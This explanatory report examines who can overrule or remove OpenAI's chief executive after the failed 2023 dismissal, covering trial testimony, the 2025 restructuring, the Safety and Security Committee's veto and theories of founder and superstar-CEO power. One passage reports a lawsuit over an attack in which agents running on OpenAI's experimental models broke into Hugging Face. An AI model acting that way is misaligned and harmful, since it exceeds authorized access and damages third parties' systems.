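# Checks on OpenAI's chief executive since the failed removal of 2023

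## The 2023 removal and OpenAI's structure then and now

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT family of language models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people generally rather than only at single tasks, benefits all of humanity. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

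Nobody has removed Altman since 2023. OpenAI has grown to a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). It also changed its legal form in October 2025. Whether anyone can still overrule or remove its chief executive depends on people's formal powers and on what happens when they try to use them. According to Altman, the founders were concerned from the start about one person having control. He told a court in May 2026 that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

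### A nonprofit in charge of a company

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee agreed in writing that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

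Shareholders in an ordinary company can elect directors and vote them out, but OpenAI's investors could do neither. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had no seat on the board, as Confino (2023) noted during the crisis in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, which had bought in through tender offers (arranged sales of shares or similar interests by a private company's employees to investors), had no seats either. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, reviewed investment papers from that year and found nothing like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named leader leaves. The directors had no duty to protect the value of investors' money and could dismiss a chief executive without asking anyone.

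Six people sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, its president and board chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, meaning directors who are not employees or managers and whom the board judges free of compromising interests. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mathews wrote that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said this only of the independent directors, and Sutskever has since testified that he held equity when he left in 2024.

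OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, with no warning and no formal meeting. The board had six members, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to reach a majority. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Sutskever recalled that the departures had various causes. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman all along, but four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

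### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The public heard of it the next day. Field (2026) reconstructed this from trial evidence in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

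At about noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman of his removal over a video call. OpenAI (2023) then announced that he would leave as chief executive and as a board member, and that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had one minute's notice of the announcement. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

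By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign so that he could come back, then let the deadline for doing so pass. Tiger Global and Sequoia were privately pressing for his return. Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side.

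Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The board instead said in a statement that it stood by its decision, and late that evening it replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, with another interim, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati had spent part of those two days trying to bring Altman back, and the two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she replied "Directionally very bad", and told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted somebody new in place that night.

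On Monday 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, though he had voted to remove Altman four days earlier. He has since testified that he was trying to save the company from being destroyed. By his account, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would contradict the mission. Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A director whose only duty is to the mission can take that position, but it was a lot to expect of employees whose jobs and equity were in the company.

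OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* therefore dates the news to Tuesday night, and Fortune (2023) dates it to early on 22 November. The "new initial board" would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats in the deal.

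Altman testified in 2026 that a key condition of his return was replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom. Musk's lawyer also pressed him about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Altman therefore got his job back and also had a say in who would supervise him.

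A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI confirmed Altman as chief executive and Murati as chief technology officer, and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board (Fortune, 2023). In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened.

### The reasons for the dismissal

The board explained little at the time. Its announcement of 17 November gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities. The Sunday statement added a complaint about his "lack of transparency". Neither included an example, and employees deciding whether to walk out had no further information. Toner gave the first specifics in a podcast interview in May 2024. The best known was that the board had learned on Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November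 2022. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) put this in its headline.

Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft reached a jury in Oakland, California. Musk, who owned a competitor, xAI, accused his former partners of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and wanted Altman removed from the company's leadership. His lawyers had strong reason to bring out the worst about Altman, but the witnesses were testifying under oath about events they had seen firsthand.

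Toner said that no single event had led to the decision. She described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty, his candor and his resistance to board oversight. She told the court that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, supported her account of the facts. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release with no communication to the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony is weaker support than a neutral colleague's would be.

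McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and repeated crises that she traced to Altman's conduct. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also thought the habit of lying had spread to others in the company. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". Her testimony helps explain why the directors treated a lack of candor as grounds for dismissal rather than a reprimand. A part-time board knows mainly what management tells it. McCauley had believed in OpenAI's nonprofit structure, but she said it worked only if the leadership kept the board informed.

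Murati, who was part of OpenAI's management, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, that he set executives against each other, and that he was at times deceptive with her. The most serious episode concerned safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Yet she called her concerns "completely management related", and she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive. In November 2023 she pushed the directors for a fuller justification for his removal because she feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner scathingly said that Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman and then waited to see which way the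 wind was blowing, when "she didn't realize that she was the wind".

Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and playing them off against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

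Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyers in October 2025 seriously weakened the memo. Most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati. He had not checked her accounts with the other people named in them, and when the lawyers asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him. He conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model discussed in the memo's passage on safety review, had gone through that review. He said the process had been "rushed" because the directors lacked experience in board matters. Four witnesses agreeing under oath is serious evidence, but Murati's and Sutskever's accounts of how Altman treated his executives come largely from one source. The complaint about oversight is better supported, since Toner and McCauley were describing what they themselves had or had not been told.

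Altman denied the charge of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified on 12 May 2026, adding that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Under cross-examination he would not accept that the old board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The outside review had also attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

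Both sides at the trial accepted that the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, but they disagreed about whether he meant to mislead. The board did not allege intent in its November 2023 statement, and a board can replace its chief executive without proving intent. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that dismissal is appropriate if the board finds that the executive is not advancing the mission. He also said that a board cannot accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Musk's version of the facts was true, but his account of a board's duties does not depend on those facts.

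### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI reorganized itself on 28 October 2025, in what it calls the recapitalization. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This removed the caps on profit, and investors now hold ordinary shares. At closing, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special shares, the Class N stock, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove those directors, though Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinized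 the restructuring, points out that the right to remove them is not exclusive. Nearly the same people sit on both organizations' boards. Altman is a director and the chief executive of both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has had the same arrangement since September 2026.

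### Four kinds of check

A check on a chief executive is a power that can stop, reverse or punish one of his decisions, or end his appointment, against his wishes. People in and around OpenAI hold four kinds of such power.

In 2023 the board used its power to remove the chief executive. Today the board of OpenAI Group can dismiss the company's chief executive, and if it will not, the Foundation's board can replace OpenAI Group's directors. Removal takes every later decision away from the chief executive, so it is poorly suited to a dispute over a single decision. Directors who object to one product launch have to be ready to risk the whole company over it.

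A veto blocks a single decision and leaves the chief executive in his post. The main source for OpenAI's vetoes is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, signed the day before the recapitalization. It requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or its material assets, or, with an exception for some acquisitions, to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model and can halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. None of these vetoes covers ordinary business, such as the chief executive's decisions about prices, hiring, team structure and research priorities.

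Investors, Microsoft and employees can put pressure on OpenAI without any legal right over the company, by withholding the money, computing power and work it cannot do without. In 2023 this leverage proved stronger than the board's formal authority. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of legal developments in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's reinstatement to "powerful investor-supplier Microsoft and an irreplaceable labor force". They used their leverage to support the chief executive against the directors. It would act as a check on Altman only if its holders were willing to use it against him, and people who expect to gain from his staying may not be.

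The fourth kind is compelled disclosure, which makes a chief executive or the company hand over information they would prefer to keep. It stops nothing directly, but it gives others information they can act on, and the directors of 2023 gave a lack of information as their reason for acting. Courts can compel testimony, as one did in the Musk trial. Under the California memorandum, the state's attorney general gets quarterly meetings with senior managers, twice-yearly access to members of a Foundation committee, and at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights. The public gets much less, chiefly a yearly report on progress toward the mission. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires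 it to publish so little.

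## Two answers: the checks are gone, or they have been rebuilt

Critics of OpenAI conclude from Altman's quick return in 2023 that nobody inside the company has any real power over him, whatever rights the Foundation holds on paper. The opposing answer has no single author. It combines Bret Taylor's claim that the nonprofit is still in control, the view that the old board lost because it handled the dismissal badly, and the promises that two state attorneys general obtained in 2025. Both sides accept that the Foundation can legally replace OpenAI Group's directors. They disagree about whether anyone would use such powers against Altman, and whether the decision would last if they did.

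### The case that the checks are gone

In 2023, the directors answered to no investor and could act without warning. If a dismissal failed even under those favorable conditions, the critics see little reason to expect a later one to succeed. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in an essay for The Economist in May 2024. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes their judgment that "even with every advantage", self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Both had lost their seats in the fight, but their argument rests on the board's failure to enforce its decision despite having full legal authority, and does not depend on who was right about Altman.

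Every director appointed since the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 knows that it led to a staff revolt. A director who now objects to something he is doing has to weigh the objection against the risk of a second revolt, at a company now worth far more.

Critics also doubt the new directors because of how they got their seats. Altman had made a new board a condition of his return, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had "secured a more favorable board". Taylor and Larry Summers, the two newcomers, said in The Economist that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Altman had the stronger position in the negotiation that led to their appointment, but that does not show that he chose them. Most of the present directors joined later and were chosen by the directors already there, since a nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board. Any debt to Altman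 probably weakens with each new appointment, but the memory of 2023 can deter any director from challenging him, however they were appointed.

By May 2025 OpenAI had given up a plan to free the company from the nonprofit. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* said the nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the company's leaders again "in theory". Axios judged that Altman had made this extremely unlikely in practice because the board was "much more tightly under his control". It pointed to the almost complete change of directors but gave no example of the new board giving way to him. The article also appeared five months before the attorneys general set their conditions.

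Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, did know those conditions when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He compared it to a corporate foundation, a charitable arm that serves the interests of the company that set it up. Weissman is right to ask what the nonprofit has done rather than what it is allowed to do, but his answer was too sweeping. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was an attempt to impose the nonprofit's values, though it failed. Zico Kolter has since testified that the Safety and Security Committee formally asked for delays to two models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He also said that nobody had pushed back, so we cannot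 tell from his testimony what would happen if Altman refused.

A year after the recapitalization, critics of the deal concluded in the *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise the company on behalf of the mission while directing it on behalf of its investors.

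The critics also pointed to business ties. About two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. Directors with money in OpenAI's suppliers and partners have more to lose from a crisis at OpenAI. That doesn't mean they would always side with Altman, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss him in 2023.

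The Foundation's powers might even protect the chief executive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) considers what would happen if most of the Foundation's directors put the company first. The Class N stock would then mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. That would make it harder for investors to replace the chief executive if the board wanted to keep him.

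### The case that they have been rebuilt

In the second answer, the 2023 removal was one badly managed dismissal, which inexperienced directors rushed and then failed to explain. Witnesses at the Musk trial blamed bad legal advice, but the experts in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. If the experts are right, better-prepared directors might have kept enough of the staff's support for the decision to survive.

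The new board began with more experience of large companies. Taylor, for instance, had chaired Twitter's board. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley's essay within days and defended Altman as "highly forthcoming". If that is true, it removes the old board's main complaint. But directors cannot easily tell when a chief executive is leaving something out, as the launch of ChatGPT had shown.

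OpenAI maintains that its nonprofit never gave up control. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) described the nonprofit as "holding the authority that guides our future", and he repeated the claim more plainly in *Built to benefit everyone*, his announcement of the recapitalization. The better argument for this side is that the Safety and Security Committee now has a written veto, so a disagreement over one model need not become a fight over who runs OpenAI.

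Taylor sounded less sure of the nonprofit's role when he testified in May 2026. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" (Not For Private Gain). The question was about researchers, so he was not denying the committee's veto. Still, Taylor chairs both boards, and he described the Foundation much as Weissman does, as a body that gives money away.

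The argument that the checks have been rebuilt also rests on two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is headquartered, each investigated the recapitalization for months. Jennings wanted OpenAI to put safety before any financial interest, and warned afterwards that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". State attorneys general could already act against a charity's directors in 2023. Since 2025 they have also had a signed list of commitments to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

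In November 2026 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack that July, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The lawsuit is good evidence that a regulator is willing to act against OpenAI. But it complicates the argument that the Foundation is a check on the company, because Bonta is suing the Foundation along with the company it supervises.

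Some of the most useful support comes from people who wanted to stop the recapitalization. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organize the campaign against the deal. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article from the day the deal closed, Hedley named two "silver linings": the safety committee's veto, and a rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Hedley thought much less of the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors, because the Foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, called the outcome better than expected. Markov agreed that the overlap was a problem but thought the law partly solved it, because the Foundation's directors owe a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

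Hedley and Markov's approval of the deal supports the claim that OpenAI kept some checks it had planned to abolish, but it does not show that the board is stronger than it was in 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed to turn the nonprofit into a charity for health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. Hedley and the other signatories of Not For Private Gain's statement called the final deal a "substantial improvement" on that plan. They also called it a "significant downgrade" from the structure before October 2025, when the nonprofit had management-level control of the company and the dismissal of 2023 nevertheless failed.

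The same statement listed ways to tell whether OpenAI was serious about the new arrangement, including a new outside director with relevant expertise, a chief executive for the Foundation who is independent of the company, and full-time staff for the safety committee. By early September 2026 the campaign had found that the Foundation still had no independent chief executive, and had seen no public sign of staff to help oversee the company. Paul Christiano, who clearly has the expertise, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

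Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, also takes a middle position. She thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals would have, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### The theory of amoral drift

Aprill worries about directors, but a theory from corporate law suggests that employees and large investors matter more. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies on the stock market lose their social commitments. Suppose a company is "clean", giving up some profit to avoid harming the public. A bidder then offers shareholders a high price for their shares, planning to run the company "dirty" and earn more. A shareholder who dislikes the harm will weigh it against the price, but will also consider how likely his own few shares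 are to decide the outcome. In a company with many shareholders, that is very unlikely, so he sells, as do others who would have preferred the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep their posts anticipate this and drop the costly commitments before any bidder appears.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist by taking power away from shareholders. The founder can write the mission into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had done much the same by 2019, but its board still lost in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, argues that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders but not from its employees and Microsoft. Both supplied things OpenAI could not replace, and both held a share of its future profits. The chapter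 calls such people and firms "superstakeholders".

Start-ups pay in equity because they have little cash, and equity changes what people want from a company. An employee on salary alone prefers a stable employer to a risky one, since she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. With equity, she shares in the gains. A skilled AI researcher also has less to fear from failure, because competitors are eager to hire. In February 2024, a sale of employees' equity valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. When the board dismissed Altman, investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' equity, and some considered writing it down to zero. Microsoft was both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

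The chapter describes its account of 2023 as speculation. Employees may also have signed the staff letter to save the company, as Sutskever says he did, or out of loyalty to Altman. The letter alone cannot show which motive mattered most.

If the theory is right, it supports the first answer, that the checks are gone. Employees who feared for their equity would have revolted however well the board had explained itself, and a more experienced board would face the same revolt. The 2025 agreements deal with the board, the committee and the regulators, and none of the commitments on Not For Private Gain's list changes how OpenAI pays its employees. Meanwhile, removing the caps on profit raised what staff and investors stand to gain. One of the chapter's remedies is to tie equity grants to safety results measured by an outside referee. Another is to raise money through bonds that the company need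 not repay if it meets its social goals, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want equity. The difficulty is finding enough investors willing to buy such bonds.

But the theory is about profit, which gives staff and investors no reason to be loyal to Altman in particular. If they came to think he was endangering the value of their shares, they could force him out with the same pressure that brought him back. The theory therefore supports a narrower claim than some critics make, which is that a board would struggle to remove him for putting profit ahead of the mission but might find it easy to remove him for losing money.

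There is also some evidence that employees with equity care about other things. In 2026, 394 people at OpenAI signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition in favor of a deliberate pace for AI development. That figure comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, though, and even speaking up may have become harder. The three wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

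Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite of amoral drift. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarizes their paper. They argue that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic put up the money, while guardians they did not elect decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They know of one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission, according to the abstract on LexBlog. Fried and Reiter's concern about the directors' power fits the second answer, that the checks have been rebuilt. OpenAI's history fits their concern less well, since the one time its directors openly defied the investors, they held out for less than a week.

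### The questions that divide the two answers

Much of this disagreement is about how particular people have behaved, or would behave, when they disagree with Altman. That is a question of fact for each group that might act as a check.

- Would the board dismiss Altman if its directors stopped trusting him, and would they hold to that decision under pressure? The first answer predicts that they would not try. The second requires them to be able to find out when he is misleading them, and to have a successor and a public explanation ready.
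- Has the Safety and Security Committee ever stopped something that Altman was determined to do? Delays that he accepted willingly fit either answer.
- Would most of the staff again threaten to leave for his sake? That depends on how much of their wealth is in OpenAI's shares, on what the board tells them, and on whether employees who disagree with him have stayed and feel able to speak.
- Could Microsoft or the newer investors still do OpenAI enough damage to decide such a dispute, and whose side would they take? In 2023 their interests matched Altman's.
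- Can an attorney general or a court make the Foundation use its powers, or remove Altman directly? If they can only fine the company or order changes to its practices, he could lose every case and still be chief executive.

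## The argument that a frontier lab needs a chief executive with a free hand

Both answers assume that somebody should be able to overrule or remove OpenAI's chief executive. The argument against this is serious, and it is strongest for a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. A company with an unusual plan may do better if people who understand the plan less well cannot overrule or remove its leader. Writers who hold this view usually have founders in mind, and Altman is one of OpenAI's founders. Founder control is a founder's power to set a company's direction and keep the top job, whether through votes or by being hard to replace.

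### Vision, speed and money

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Goshen and Hamdani ask why a founder would keep a controlling block of shares when it ties up much of her wealth in one company and is hard to sell. They think many founders keep control because they have a plan that they sincerely believe will earn more than the market rate, and want to protect it from investors who might lose patience. They call this belief an "idiosyncratic vision" and consider it a better reason for keeping control than the usual explanation, which is that control lets a founder divert money from the other shareholders.

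Outsiders cannot check some parts of a founder's vision. She may be unable to explain her idea without giving it away to competitors, or may have nothing to offer except her own conviction. When the plan misses a deadline, investors cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck, a passing technical problem or a founder who is not up to the job. They also know that a founder who has privately given up hope might keep asking for money. Their natural protection is the right to fire her or close the business, but they may use it shortly before the plan would have worked. More reporting would not solve this, because she and the investors can look at the same facts and still disagree.

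Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted cars to sell, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. They shut the company down. Investors in his second company replaced him. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great successes of business history. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also did well without him, producing the car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story shows how much founders value control but does not prove that founders are always right.

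An AI lab's bets on computing power have something in common with Ford's insistence on his design. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Nobody outside the company could have been sure in advance that the money was well spent. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter its lawyers sent in May 2025 to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, after a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The letter also reports that, among OpenAI's competitors, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on capital that year and Google had committed $75 billion to AI.

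A lab has to reserve chips, electricity and data centers long before it knows what its models will earn, and a supplier with scarce chips wants to deal with someone who can commit the lab. Altman has described OpenAI's dealings with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in personal terms. In November 2026 he said that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang "took one of the earliest big bets on us" (Constantin, *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’*, 2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI earlier that year. A chief executive who had to win over a part-time board before each chip deal might lose the chips to a rival who could decide alone.

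Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, defended strong founders in his popular 2024 essay "Founder Mode". The standard advice to founders of growing companies is to hire good managers and leave them alone. Graham thought this advice had damaged many companies, and that founders do better when they stay involved well below the level of their direct subordinates. The essay supports giving Altman wide authority over OpenAI's work, but it does not argue that directors should be unable to dismiss him.

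Another argument for a free hand is that investors will avoid a company that could lose its leader overnight. OpenAI wrote in its letter to Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, but it attributed this to its structure at the time, which capped profits and did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". The investors who did commit money made it conditional on changes to that structure. The letter does not mention a fear of losing Altman, and it even highlights the nonprofit's future power to remove the new company's directors "at any time, for any reason".

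OpenAI's lawyers were writing to a regulator who wanted to hear that the nonprofit would stay in charge, so they were unlikely to volunteer that investors wanted Altman protected from the nonprofit. Investors' actions are better evidence. By the spring of 2025 OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss Altman, and every investor knew it had done so once. The valuation has nearly tripled since then, although the Foundation can replace the company's directors. Investors may dislike the risk of a sudden dismissal, but they have continued to invest.

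### How a leader gains power without votes

In Goshen and Hamdani's theory, the founder in control holds a majority of the shares as well as the votes, so she bears most of the loss if she is wrong. But Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The right to choose directors belongs to the Foundation, so even a large holding of ordinary shares today would not give it to him. Any free hand he has must therefore come from something other than share ownership.

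Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, suggest that a chief executive's power might come from investors' belief that the executive is uniquely valuable to the company. They call such an executive a superstar. The belief can give the executive power even if it is mistaken, and even if the executive owns little of the company. Reed Hastings owned 1.79% of Netflix, and Steve Jobs owned less than 1% of Apple.

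A superstar chief executive can sway directors who are doing their best and who neither fear him nor are in his debt. If he proposes a large acquisition, the directors may doubt it, but they and the investors all credit the company's success to his judgment, so they doubt themselves instead. If he objects to a promising candidate for the board, they may decide that an excellent new colleague is not worth an unhappy chief executive.

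Shareholders behave in a similar way. For years, Netflix ignored shareholder votes to change how the company was governed. Shareholders punished some other directors with low votes but kept re-electing Hastings. The board gave way only in early 2022, after the share price fell sharply.

Lawyers and judges have since taken up the idea. A 2025 paper, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025), likewise traces such executives' authority more to charisma than to shareholdings. In January 2024, a Delaware judge quoted Hamdani and Kastiel when she treated Elon Musk, whose stake had been about 22%, as Tesla's controlling shareholder in a case about his pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

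More independent and experienced directors may not have solved OpenAI's problem. Hamdani and Kastiel expect directors to be reluctant to confront a superstar chief executive, even when they have no ties to the executive and are committed to the shareholders. They point to Uber and WeWork, private companies where sophisticated venture capital investors sat on the board and still failed to restrain the founder.

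But a superstar chief executive's power extends only as far as the contribution investors think he makes, and it can disappear once they lose faith in him. If they think he adds 5% to a company's value, they will tolerate misconduct only until it costs more than 5%. John Schnatter founded the pizza chain Papa John's, owned almost 30% of it and starred in its advertisements, but he lost his job as chief executive after his public criticism of the National Football League hurt the company's shares and sales. When he later resigned as chair over offensive remarks on a conference call, the share price closed 11% higher.

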